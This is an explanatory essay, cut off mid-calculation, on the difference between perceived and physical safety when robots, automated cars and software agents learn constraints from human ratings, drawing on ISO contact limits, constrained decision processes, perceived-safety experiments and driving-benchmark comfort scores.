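# Perceived safety and physical safety as targets for learned constraints

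## The question and the terms it needs

A machine that works near people is physically safe when the injury or damage it might cause is unlikely enough and mild enough, whatever anyone feels about it. Its perceived safety is how safe a person feels, or judges themselves to be, near it. A machine can have one kind of safety without the other, and this matters most when a system learns its limits from people's judgements of its behaviour.

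Suppose a robot arm passes parts to a worker at a bench. When the worker reaches for a part as the arm swings in, the arm always stops four centimetres from the back of the worker's hand. Engineers have tested the stopping function, and even if it failed, the arm moves too slowly to exceed any injury limit on contact. The worker still flinches. The arm's software learns from people which motions to avoid, and the worker labels this one "unsafe". The software could treat the label as a report of a safety violation and keep the arm further away, which would slow the arm's work. But the worker may be reporting something else that is real, such as fear. The same problem arises when an automated car frightens its passenger, or when a software agent, a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task, does something harmless that looks like a disaster.

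### Physical safety

Machine designers take their basic vocabulary from ISO 12100, a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) quotes the standard's definitions of harm as "physical injury or damage to health" and of a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In a draft revision from October 2025, ISO (2025) keeps this wording and adds a definition of tolerable risk, the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society".

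In the example, the moving arm is the hazard, a bruised or crushed hand is the harm, and the risk depends on how likely and how bad that injury is. The flinch is not part of this chain unless the fright itself damages health. "Low enough" is still a human judgement, but a society makes it in advance, and it does not depend on how nervous the worker on shift is. The draft does not cover damage to property. Software agents need a wider notion of harm, since most of the damage they can do is lost files and lost money.

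Definitions of safety around robots differ in how much harm they allow. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues, 2021) quotes the roboticists Haddadin and Croft, who define safety as "ensuring that only mild contusions may occur in worst case scenarios", which makes a bruise acceptable. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, is stricter. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, it rules out even slight injuries and requires that unintended contact not load the body beyond the onset of pain.

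The specification expresses this as limits on force and peak pressure. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, prints the table, which gives both limits for each of 29 points on the body. A contact fails if it exceeds either limit. For a trapped hand, the force limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and the pressure limit on the back of the non-dominant hand is 190 newtons per square centimetre. Both limits double for a brief impact, but those for the skull and face do not.

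The pressure limits come from an experiment on 100 people. IFA's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes how a small plunger pressed on each point with steadily growing force and the subjects pushed a button when they reached their pain threshold. DGUV's table uses the third quartile of the results as the limit, so three quarters of the measured thresholds lay at or below it, and a contact right at the limit would hurt most people a little. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications to find the point below which not even minor injuries occur.

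So part of the physical limit rests on what people said they felt, but they were reporting pain at the skin, which is much narrower than a judgement of danger. *A Statistical Model* describes a later experiment on 112 people that separated the two with some care. The experimenters trained subjects to tell pain from discomfort. They also gave them sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense up before the load was applied, which meant the measurement excluded almost everything that alarms people about a robot.

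An engineer cannot program a pain threshold directly, so the limit has to become a limit on speed. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the steps. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, with the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness $k$. On impact the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force peaks. Setting the energy that the collision puts into the spring equal to the most it can hold at the permitted force $F_{\max}$ gives

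$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2 = \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\mu}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

A robot may therefore move faster if it is lighter or can only hit softer tissue. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, calculate the permitted speed for hitting the back of a hand that cannot recoil. For the UR10e, a common arm with about 30 kilograms of moving parts, it is 0.26 metres per second under the limit for the first half second of contact, and 0.13 if the hand stays trapped for longer. Yet in their 2,250 collision measurements, some set-ups stayed within the force limit at up to four times the prescribed speed. Speed is a cautious proxy here, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

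The main standard for industrial robots now includes these limits. ISO 10218-2, published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, and Zanella and colleagues report that its Annex M reproduces the contact limits unchanged. The annex is "informative", which in ISO's usage means that it gives guidance rather than requirements. The standard covers only workplaces with adult workers. It excludes consumer products, service robots used among the public and machines that carry people, so its limits do not establish what is safe for a child in a kitchen.

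### Perceived safety, perceived risk and comfort

The terms for perceived safety are much less settled. Rubagotti and colleagues reviewed 114 papers on robots, drones and automated vehicles and found "psychological safety", "mental safety" and "subjective safety" used for roughly what they call perceived safety. One robotics definition they cite combines the user's perception of danger with the user's comfort.

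Comfort is better treated separately from perceived safety. Comfort is the absence of unpleasant bodily or mental states. It overlaps with perceived safety when the unpleasant state is fear, but it also covers jolts, noise and motion sickness, so a passenger can feel sick in a car they believe is safe. Nor does comfort guarantee physical safety, since a passenger can be comfortable in a car that is about to crash.

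Perceived risk is narrower than either. It is a person's own estimate of danger at a given moment, which researchers often collect as a rating during a ride. A person can still feel safe in general when their perceived risk briefly rises. Rubagotti and colleagues cite a definition of surprise as a gap between expectation and reality, so a person can be surprised without believing that they are in danger.

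The arm was physically safe for the worker at the bench. The worker's perceived risk may have jumped for half a second, or the worker may only have been surprised. Asked at the end of the shift whether the robot is safe, the same worker might well say yes, but also say that working next to it is unpleasant. The single label "unsafe" could refer to any of these reactions.

### Harm and alarm in four combinations

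Behaviour can be harmful or harmless, and it can be alarming or reassuring. "Harmful" has to include near misses, where behaviour carried a real risk of injury but luck prevented it. The examples below are invented.

| | Robot | Vehicle | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and reassuring | An arm slows early and waits at the edge of the bench until the worker has taken the part. | A car leaves a long gap and brakes gently for a red light. | An agent asks before it moves old files to a folder from which the user can restore them. |
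| Harmless but alarming | An arm stops reliably four centimetres from a hand, at a speed that could not injure it. | At walking pace, a car squeezes past an empty parked van with a gap that it has measured accurately. | An agent wipes a disposable copy of a database, and the user takes it for the original. |
| Harmful but reassuring | A slow, quiet arm carries an unguarded blade past a worker's wrist. | A car glides towards a crossing without having detected the pedestrian on it, while the passenger reads. | An agent reports a finished backup in a tidy summary after overwriting the only good copy. |
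| Harmful and alarming | A heavy arm swings at full speed through the space where a worker is leaning. | A car runs a red light into cross traffic. | An agent deletes a company's live customer records while the staff watch and cannot stop it. |

The choice between avoiding alarm and avoiding danger matters only in the middle rows, because the two match in the top and bottom rows. A system that avoids whatever frightens people gives up the harmless behaviour in the second row and gets no warning of the danger in the third.

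Cases like the third row are a practical worry in industry. Zanella and colleagues warn that people believe "cobots", robots built to work beside humans, are safe by design, and that this belief leads to inadequate control measures. ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the new standard because only a whole application, including the tool and the workpiece, can be collaborative. The standard's introduction contrasts a hot metal bolt, a small but harmful load, with a box of paper tissues, a large but harmless one, and someone judging by size would misjudge both.

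Alarm also depends on the observer. The passenger in the gliding car is calm while the pedestrian is terrified, so one event can belong in two rows. Harm does not depend on the observer, although an event can harm one person and not another.

### What a constraint is

A constraint is a limit that a system must respect while it pursues its task. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, for instance the positions and speeds of the arm and the worker's hand. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the chances of each possible next state depend only on the current state and that action. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process asks for the policy that solves

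$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, a score for progress on the task, and $c$ is the cost function, which scores how much each action in each state counts against the constraint. The factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps weigh less than earlier ones. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. The budget $d$ is the highest expected cumulative cost that the designer will allow. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cumulative cost is at most $d$. The problem needs the reward as well as the constraint because, as Zanella and colleagues remark, a robot that stays switched off trivially satisfies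 the safety standards.

A penalty instead multiplies the cost by a fixed weight and subtracts it from the reward. The agent maximises the difference, so enough reward can offset any amount of cost. Suppose that an arm earns one point for each part it packs and loses five for each close approach to a hand. A shortcut that needs one close approach and yields eight extra parts gains three points, so the arm will take it at every chance, even a hundred times a shift. Under a constraint that allows an average of one close approach per shift, the arm takes the shortcut about once a shift, even if the value of a part doubles. The right penalty weight can produce the same behaviour, and many training methods search for it by raising the weight whenever the cost exceeds the limit $d$. But the right weight changes whenever the rewards do, while $d$ stays where the designer set it.

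The constraint above limits an average, so it allows rare breaches. If costs are never negative, a budget of zero allows none. The ISO speed limit has this stricter form, with a cost of 1 whenever the arm exceeds its permitted speed, a cost of 0 otherwise, and a budget $d$ of 0.

The mathematics leaves open what $c$ measures. Engineers can write it from force limits or stopping distances, or a system can infer it from people's demonstrations, comparisons, labels or interventions. A cost inferred this way is a learned constraint, and the people whose judgements serve as training data are its raters. If the raters mark every close approach as unsafe, the learned cost will be high four centimetres from the hand, where the force calculation gives zero. If a single cost function combines fright and danger, both count against the same budget, so the system can put people in slightly more danger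 without exceeding the budget if it frightens them slightly less.

### The answers on offer

One answer is that the cost function should cover only injury and damage, never alarm, so the arm keeps its path. A designer who takes this view can still try to reduce the worker's flinch by explaining the robot to the worker, changing the robot's appearance, or giving it a small reward for keeping its distance. But the designer can trade the worker's comfort against speed, and a lack of comfort doesn't violate the constraint.

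The opposite answer is that behaviour that frightens someone always breaks the limit, even if no one could have been hurt, so the arm must stay further back. Anyone who holds this view has to specify whose alarm matters, since a nervous visitor and a worker with ten years at the same bench will be alarmed by different things.

An intermediate view is that alarm counts under some conditions. The fright might be severe or lasting enough to damage health, or a startled worker might jerk a hand into something sharp. Alarm might also be evidence of a risk that the engineers missed. On this view, whether the arm is unsafe depends on facts about the bench and the worker that the label "unsafe" does not include.

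A designer who wants a system to avoid alarming people must decide whether alarm and injury share one limit or have separate limits. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) proposes a separate limit for alarm. Its design adds perceived safety as a further constraint on top of a layer that keeps contacts within biomechanical limits. One component keeps the probability of startled movements within a range that the designer can set.

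## What makes a robot feel unsafe

Designers can set a separate limit on alarm only if they can measure alarm and predict what causes it. The evidence on robots comes mostly from small experiments, each with one or two machines and a few dozen people, mostly young adults. The most useful experiments for separating alarm from danger changed how people felt while leaving the physical danger roughly the same.

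### How researchers measure perceived safety

Researchers usually measure perceived safety with a questionnaire. Rubagotti and colleagues trace the best-known one to Bartneck and colleagues, who introduced it in 2009 as one of the five Godspeed questionnaires on how people perceive robots. People mark a point between two opposite words, such as "anxious" and "relaxed". *Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2021) uses the same type of questionnaire with eight pairs of words. Four pairs describe how the person felt: insecure or secure, anxious or relaxed, uncomfortable or comfortable, lacking control or in control. The other four describe the robot as threatening or safe, unfamiliar or familiar, unreliable or reliable, scary or calming.

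Only some of these pairs have much to do with danger. Someone who finds a robot unfamiliar and unreliable but harmless will still give it a fairly low safety score. People also answer after the event, so the score can't show which moment frightened them. Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, add that people tend to choose answers near the middle of a scale, and that memory affects their answers when they fill in the same form repeatedly.

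Body sensors avoid some of these problems because they record continuously and don't require people to answer questions. Skin conductance has a slowly changing baseline, with sharp spikes that follow moments of psychological arousal. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to fall under acute stress. Both measures are proxies because they reflect the nervous system's general arousal, which indicates how strong an emotion is but not whether it is pleasant. A delighted person and a frightened one can therefore produce similar spikes in skin conductance.

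The signals are also noisy. Akalin and colleagues had to discard the wristband data of 11 of their 27 participants. Average heart rate was highest in the opening part of the experiment, the part participants rated safest. The researchers trained a program to predict from the wristband data whether a person's safety rating was above or below that person's own average. It was right 79% of the time, against 57% for a program that used facial expressions. But each data point drew on a minute of signal and neighbouring points overlapped, so the program may have been tested on stretches of signal very close to those it had learned from.

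A third approach is to measure what people do, such as how far they stay from the robot or how fast they walk. Things other than fear also affect these measures. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* (2026), Haney, Ammons and Choi had people walk to a shelf while a robot drove to the same place. The maximum distance between person and robot was largest when the robot was slowest, probably because it had fallen behind. Average walking speed hardly changed, but the room was less than four metres wide, which left people little space to react.

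*A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction* (Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the field has no standard measure of perceived safety and recommends combining several. Combining measures helps most when they agree, but in several of the experiments below they do not.

### Speed, nearness and unpredictable movement

A faster robot hits harder, and Haney and colleagues, working for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, tested whether people also find it more frightening. In their experiment, 56 adults loaded boxes onto a virtual warehouse robot. Each person completed 18 trials, one for every combination of three heights of shelving on the robot (0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres), three speeds (0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second) and two routes (straight down an aisle or curving around the end of a shelf). After each trial,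 participants rated their fear and surprise from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much").

The height of the shelving made no difference to fear or surprise ratings, and speed mattered only on the curved route. At the top speed, fear averaged 1.29 on the curve and 1.05 on the straight, while surprise averaged 1.72 and 1.28. Haney and colleagues think this is because people could see the robot better on the straight route. A real robot coming fast around a corner would also be more dangerous than one in plain view, so the ratings matched the danger depicted. The differences are small, though, and every fear average was close to the bottom of the scale, as one would expect with a virtual robot. The robot being virtual may also explain why height made no difference, since earlier studies with physical robots found that people felt less safe when a taller one approached.

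Héraïz-Bekkis, Ganesh and colleagues, in *Robot Movement Uncertainty Determines Human Discomfort in Co-worker Scenarios*, tried to separate the effect of unpredictability from the effects of speed and nearness. Participants repeatedly slid a stylus across a table to a target line while a robot arm swept a padded stick towards the stylus's path and back. In one pattern, the stick came right up to the person's normal path every time. In two others, it often stopped short, by a distance that varied from sweep to sweep and averaged 13 millimetres in one pattern and 26 in the other. The peak speed was the same in all three patterns, but the regular pattern had the highest average speed because the stick travelled further.

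If nearness or average speed determined discomfort, the regular pattern should have been the worst. The researchers' alternative was that discomfort depends on how uncertain people are about where the robot will stop. Write $m_j$ for the closest that the stick came to the person's normal path during reach $j$. Discomfort on reach $k$ is then

$$\delta_k = \gamma\,\operatorname{SD}(m_1, m_2, \ldots, m_{k-1}),$$

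where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and $\gamma$ is an unknown constant. A stick that always stops in the same place has a spread of zero, however close that place is.

The researchers measured discomfort by how far people bent their reach away from the robot. Among the 18 people with usable data, the average was 41 millimetres with the regular pattern, 53 with the moderately irregular one and 60 with the most irregular one. The regular pattern disturbed people least even though the robot came closest and moved fastest, on average, when following it. The uncertainty model predicts this order, although only the difference between 41 and 60 was statistically significant.

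It is less clear that bending away measures discomfort. Its correlation with reported anxiety was only 0.24, which means each accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, and anxiety ratings did not differ significantly between the patterns. Participants had been told not to bump into the robot, so they may just have been careful to leave a wider margin when they couldn't tell where the stick would stop. Either way, their reaction made sense, because unpredictable movement makes a collision harder to avoid, even if a collision with this stick would have been soft.

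In their taxonomy, Akalin and colleagues describe an experiment by Lasota and Shah (2015) in which people felt safer and more comfortable with a robot that planned its motion around them than with a standard one. Akalin and colleagues had concluded from it in 2021 that a robot can prevent every collision and still leave people feeling less safe than they might. Legibility, the degree to which observers can correctly infer what a machine will do from its behaviour, seems to help too. The taxonomy cites a study in which people felt safer around an autonomous forklift when it projected its intended path onto the floor. Such a projection may well also reduce the danger, because people can step out of the way.

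The object in a robot's hand matters as well. Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers*, put 48 people in a laboratory kitchen where an arm on a ceiling rail brought them nine objects, from a sponge to a chef's knife. The participants set the arm's speed and stopping distance themselves and repeated the approach until it felt comfortable. In an earlier online survey, people had rated how dangerous each object seemed in a robot's grip, on a scale from 0 to 100. If $p$ is that rating, the preferred speed $v$ in centimetres per second and the preferred stopping distance $x$ in centimetres were roughly

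$$v = 73.3 - 0.105\,p, \qquad x = 15.2 + 0.144\,p.$$

For the sponge, rated 7.4, this gives a speed of about 73 centimetres per second and a distance of about 16 centimetres. For the knife, rated 70.8, it gives about 66 centimetres per second and 25 centimetres. People wanted the knife to arrive slightly more slowly and stop 9 centimetres further away, even though the robot held it with the handle towards them. This preference is reasonable, since a knife does more damage than a sponge if something goes wrong.

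Even the speed that participants found comfortable when the arm carried a knife was about two and a half times the speed limit that Svarny and colleagues calculated for a UR10e arm hitting the back of a hand. The kitchen robot was a different arm, so this doesn't show that it was unsafe. But a person choosing a comfortable speed has no way of working out the force of a collision. Participants also kept the arm slightly slower and further away when its gripper was empty than when it carried something like a sponge. Several said that the open gripper "looks a bit like it's going to choke you".

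### Alarm without added danger

Akalin and colleagues tried to make people feel less safe in several ways. Their 27 participants, aged 20 to 37, sat in a chair and played a quiz with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. Most had never seen a real robot. They filled in the eight-pair questionnaire after each of five conditions.

| Condition | What the robot did | Perceived safety, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
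| Baseline | Asked easy questions and said "correct" or "wrong". | 3.70 |
| Negative feedback | Responded to every answer with a belittling remark, even when the answer was right. | 3.34 |
| Unpredictable behaviour | Announced an error and shut down for 30 seconds, then drove up to about 0.6 metres from the person with an alarming sound and opened and closed its hands. | 3.54 |
| Loss of control | Came to about 0.6 metres, set sums and demanded an answer every 1.5 seconds. | 2.97 |
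| Speech failure | Failed to respond for 30 seconds at a time, then marked right answers wrong. | 2.90 |

The sudden approach with the alarming sound most resembled a physical threat, yet its rating did not differ significantly from the baseline. Participants gave the lowest rating to a robot that was hard of hearing. Akalin and colleagues suggest that people tolerated the sudden approach because it was brief and did not spoil the game. Several participants also said they felt comfortable because the experimenter could come in if anything went wrong.

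Part of the result may come from the questionnaire. A robot that mishears will lose points on "unreliable or reliable", and one that pesters a seated person will lose them on "lacking control or in control", even if nobody expects to get hurt. The same overlap inflates the reported correlations between perceived safety and separate measures of comfort (0.78) and sense of control (0.72), because the questionnaire's eight pairs already include both ideas. Still, it's reasonable to feel less safe with a robot that malfunctions, since one that can't hear properly might have other faults.

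The participants' comments brought out something that the researchers had not planned to test. Many could not tell whether the robot had failed or their own English pronunciation was to blame. One person pressed the button on the sensor wristband seven times in the hope that it would correct the robot. From this study and two earlier ones, together with other people's research, Akalin and colleagues drew up their taxonomy of six factors behind perceived safety:

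- the context of use, since people said they would feel safer with a robot that finds lost objects than with one that reminds them to take important medication
- comfort
- experience and familiarity with robots
- predictability and transparency, which mean understanding what the robot will do next and what it is doing now and why
- the sense of control over the interaction
- trust

A designer can influence these factors through the robot's appearance, functions, movement and social behaviour. The taxonomy does not specify which property affects which factor, or how strongly, because there is too little evidence. None of the six factors is the probability or severity of injury, although several will often correlate with it.

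Posture provides a cleaner test than speech failure. In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) had 21 people walk past Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, in a corridor 1.2 metres wide and at a crossing. In its "dominant" form, the robot trotted on straight legs with its arm raised. In its "submissive" form, it crawled on bent legs with its arm folded away. Its maximum speed was half a metre per second in both forms. Each person met the robot 32 times and rated it on the same eight pairs of words.

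The dominant robot scored 3.2 for safety and the submissive one 3.5. People kept the same distance from both. Some found the dominant robot intimidating because it seemed to look them in the eye, but they had mistaken the hand at the end of its arm for a face. One participant instead thought the submissive robot's crouch made it look like an animal stalking its prey, as if "it might pounce".

The two forms differed slightly in how dangerous they were. One person worried about touching the taller robot while swinging their arms, and another thought the lower one was slower, which may well have been true, since it crawled. But most of the comments were about being intimidated. Appearance had a similar effect in a study cited by Akalin and colleagues, where people rated a lifelike android less safe than a plainer humanoid or Keepon, a small robot that does not resemble a living thing.

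Gupta and colleagues measured stress in people who were not interacting with the robots around them. Seventeen participants sat in an apartment while Spot, a smaller robot dog called Go1, or both walked about. The robots travelled through the rooms in some trials and searched them in others. Participants watched the same relaxing nature video before and after the eight trials. Skin conductance and heart rate variability both indicated more stress with the robots than during the videos. Gupta and colleagues report that a program using these signals identified 82.5% of the robot trials and 70% of the videos when tested on people whose data was not used to train it.

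The signals may partly reflect interest or noise, since stress is not the only thing that could differ between sitting in a room with a walking robot and watching a nature video. Comparisons between the robot trials are more informative. People showed more stress when the robots were travelling through than when they were searching, although the searching robots spent more time near them. The researchers suggest that people got used to a robot that stayed around, but they did not test this. Two robots seemed to cause more stress than one when the researchers pooled everyone's data, but not when they compared trials within each person. Whether people sat alone or together made no difference.

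These experiments suggest a rough division between features that affect both perceived and physical safety and those that affect only perceived safety. Speed, nearness and unpredictable movement can increase both alarm and danger, because they make a collision harder, leave less time to react or make the robot more difficult to avoid. Alarm only loosely tracks danger, since a fast robot on a straight path frightened nobody, and a close robot that moved regularly disturbed people less than a distant, erratic one. Posture and an apparent face change the safety ratings without changing the force of a collision. Unfamiliarity also belongs in this second group, except that someone new to the robot may move in ways that make an accident more likely. A learned constraint that scored only how safe people felt would therefore penalise a raised arm as well as a fast approach around a corner.

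### A safety index fitted to people's ratings

One way to connect the two kinds of safety is to start from a physical formula and adjust it until it matches what people report. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, did this with an index that depends on how far away the robot is and how fast it is approaching:

$$G = \left[\frac{d - D_{\min} - s\,\dfrac{v^2}{2A_{\max}}}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}\right]^{\rho}$$

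$d$ is the distance between robot and person, $v$ is their relative speed and $A_{\max}$ is the robot's maximum braking, so $v^2/2A_{\max}$ is its stopping distance. The sign $s$ is $+1$ when they are getting closer and $-1$ when they are moving apart. $D_{\min}$ is the smallest acceptable distance, for example 0.46 metres, and $D_{\max}$ is a distance that counts as fully safe, for example 3.7 metres. Both figures come from research on personal space. The formula limits values to between 0 and 1.

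The bracket is the share of the safe distance that would remain if the robot braked now. The exponent $\rho$ (rho) adjusts this share to the person. If a robot approaches at 0.75 metres per second from 2 metres away and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, its stopping distance is 0.28 metres and the bracket is $(2 - 0.46 - 0.28)/3.24$, or about 0.39. With $\rho = 1$ the index is also 0.39. With $\rho = 2$ it drops to 0.15, which suits a nervous person, and with $\rho = 0.29$ it rises to 0.76.

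To find each person's $\rho$, Pandey and colleagues staged a medical evacuation with 61 participants. A robot collected 31 of them, who played casualties, and carried them along an 11-metre route. The other 30 stood by and watched. Everyone went through six trials, two each with the robot driving itself slowly, driving itself fast and under remote control. After each trial they rated how safe they had felt during different parts of it. The researchers then chose the value of $\rho$ that minimised

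$$\sum_i \bigl(g_i - G_i(\rho)\bigr)^2,$$

where $g_i$ is the safety that the person reported and $G_i(\rho)$ is the index calculated from the recorded distances and speeds.

The average $\rho$ was 0.29 for the casualties and 0.97 for the bystanders. Pandey and colleagues interpret the lower value as a sign that the casualties were more comfortable and felt safer, but this conflicts with their other results. On a scale from 1 ("unsafe") to 7 ("overly safe"), the casualties rated the robot 4.23 on average, while the bystanders rated it 5.46. The fitted index was also lower for casualties, at 0.85 compared with 0.94 for bystanders, and Pandey and colleagues conclude that bystanders reported higher safety.

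The conflict disappears once the robot's distance is taken into account. Working backwards from the averages gives only approximate values, but an index of 0.85 and a $\rho$ of 0.29 imply a bracket of about 0.57 for the casualties, compared with about 0.94 for the bystanders. Ignoring the stopping distance, these brackets correspond to distances of 2.3 metres and 3.5 metres. The casualties gave somewhat lower ratings, but the robot was much nearer to them. A low $\rho$ therefore means that someone felt safer than the distance alone would predict, though they may still not have felt very safe.

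This would matter if a robot used $\rho$ to decide how close to come, as Pandey and colleagues envisage. A slow-moving robot that kept the index at 0.8 could come within about 2 metres of the average casualty but would have to stay 3 metres from the average bystander, even though casualties had rated it less safe than bystanders had.

The finding on repetition has a similar problem. Casualties rated the events as safer on the second trial in each mode than on the first (4.11 out of 5, up from 3.58), but their fitted index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Pandey and colleagues go by the index and conclude that repeated exposure made casualties feel less safe. But they fitted a single $\rho$ to all of a person's trials, so one person's index can change only if the recorded distances or speeds change. The fall suggests that the robot came nearer or moved faster the second time, or that its camera recorded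 it that way, but it can't show that anyone felt less safe.

### How much people differ and whether they get used to robots

Among the bystanders in the evacuation study, $\rho$ averaged 0.97 but reached 2.87 for the most cautious person. Pandey and colleagues sorted the casualties into four groups and the bystanders into five, leaving one outlier in each role, and they argue that people fall into distinct types. The data show that people differ, but they are weak evidence for distinct types, because some of the groups had only two or three members and a clustering program can divide thirty people into groups even if their feelings vary smoothly.

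Attempts to predict who will be alarmed have given mixed results. In the quiz experiment, people who scored high on neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions, felt less safe (a correlation of −0.56) and less in control (−0.74). Men's safety ratings averaged 3.67 and women's 3.06, but only ten participants were men. Haney and colleagues, with twice as many participants, found no effect of sex, age or experience with robots on fear or surprise.

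Experience with a robot can even make people feel less safe around it. Hashimoto and colleagues expected people who had met Spot in person to feel safer than those who knew it only from photos and videos, but the people who had met it felt slightly less safe, with ratings of 3.3 versus 3.5. One participant lost confidence after the robot seemed to stumble. Another correctly noticed that it sometimes stopped for people and sometimes kept walking, and found this inconsistency unsettling.

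Habituation, the fading of a reaction with repetition, is just as uneven. In the virtual warehouse, surprise declined over the 18 trials but fear did not, although fear started so low that it had little room to fall. The casualties in the evacuation study felt safer the second time, while the bystanders' ratings stayed at about 4.3 out of 5. Participants in the stylus experiment bent away from the robot by the same amount from the 11th reach to the 100th, which makes sense if they were being careful rather than anxious.

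Each person in these experiments took part in a single session, and the longest timed session lasted about 90 minutes. A worker who flinches at a robot on the first morning may have stopped by the end of the month, and labels collected on the first morning would not reflect that change.

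## Comfort and perceived risk in automated vehicles

A passenger in an automated car can't move away from the machine, as people in the robot experiments often could, and the car can also injure pedestrians and other drivers. Developers assess comfort mostly by how the car moves, such as how hard it brakes and how sharply it turns. Perceived risk and actual danger also depend on what the car might hit.

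### Measuring motion and gaps

Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, in metres per second squared (m/s²). It includes braking and cornering, which pushes people sideways even at a constant speed. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed (m/s³). A car that goes from coasting to braking at 4 m/s² within half a second has a jerk of 8 m/s³, which passengers feel as a lurch. If the car takes two seconds to reach the same deceleration, the jerk is 2 m/s³.

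Two other measures describe the space between vehicles. For a car at speed $v_F$ that is a gap $g$ behind another car at speed $v_L$,

$$\text{time headway} = \frac{g}{v_F}, \qquad \text{time to collision} = \frac{g}{v_F - v_L}.$$

Time headway is how long the following car takes to cover the gap to the car ahead. Time to collision is how long the two cars have before they touch if neither changes speed. Engineers treat it as infinite if the following car is not catching up. Both measures are proxies for the risk of a crash.

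### How planning benchmarks score comfort

The part of the software that chooses a car's path and speed is its planner. Developers compare planners on benchmarks, which put them through recorded traffic scenes and score the result. One widely used benchmark is nuPlan, from the automated-driving company Motional. The documentation, Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, defines comfort as staying within seven bounds:

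| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Jerk along the direction of travel | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Rate of turning | 0.95 radians per second (about 54 degrees) |
| Change in the rate of turning | 1.93 radians per second squared |

A car fails nuPlan's comfort test for the whole scene if it exceeds any bound at any moment. Motional set the bounds by examining how expert drivers drove, so a pass means that the car moved much as those drivers did, not that passengers would call the ride comfortable. In *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026) tested braking on 41 passengers in a real automated car on a test track. The passengers generally preferred braking at 1.5 or 2.5 m/s² to 3.5 m/s², and nuPlan's braking bound is higher than all three.

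nuPlan also tests time to collision. It projects every vehicle forward at its present speed and heading for up to three seconds, and the car passes if it always has more than 0.95 seconds before contact. The final score is a weighted average of several such results. According to Dauner (2023), time to collision and progress along the route have a weight of 5 each, keeping to the speed limit has 4, and comfort has 2. Failing the comfort test therefore costs at most an eighth of the score.

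NAVSIM, a later benchmark built on nuPlan's data, uses the same comfort bounds. As Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, describe it, the score is

$$\text{score} = N \times D \times \frac{5T + 5P + 2C}{12}.$$

$T$ is 1 if the time to collision stays above 0.9 seconds and 0 otherwise, $P$ is progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and $C$ is 1 if the car stays within the comfort bounds and 0 otherwise. $D$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. $N$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with a person or another vehicle, and 0.5 if it hits a single object such as a traffic cone. A planner that brakes too hard but does everything else right scores 10/12, or 0.83. One that hits a pedestrian scores 0, even if it drove smoothly. So within a scene, collisions work much like a constraint, while discomfort is only penalized.

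Dauner and colleagues also scored a simulated car that kept going straight at a constant speed. In difficult scenes, it got 100 out of 100 for comfort, slightly more than the human drivers' 99.9, because the comfort score measures smoothness, and a car can move smoothly without responding to its surroundings. Its overall score was 22.4, compared with 94.9 for the human drivers.

The second version of NAVSIM gives comfort more weight. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, 2026) lists two comfort tests that together make up 4 of 16 points, compared with 2 of 12 before. One checks that a plan fits the car's recent motion. The other, which Cao (2025) describes, compares each new plan with the previous one over the period both cover, and the planner fails if they differ too much in acceleration, jerk or turning. This penalises a car that keeps wavering, but it can also penalise a planner that rightly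 changes course when a child runs into the road. A planner can still trade comfort against progress, as Kirby points out, whereas a collision reduces the score to zero.

### A comfort limit that causes a collision

Suppose that a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, and that the car brakes without any delay. To stop from speed $v$ within distance $d$ it needs a steady deceleration of

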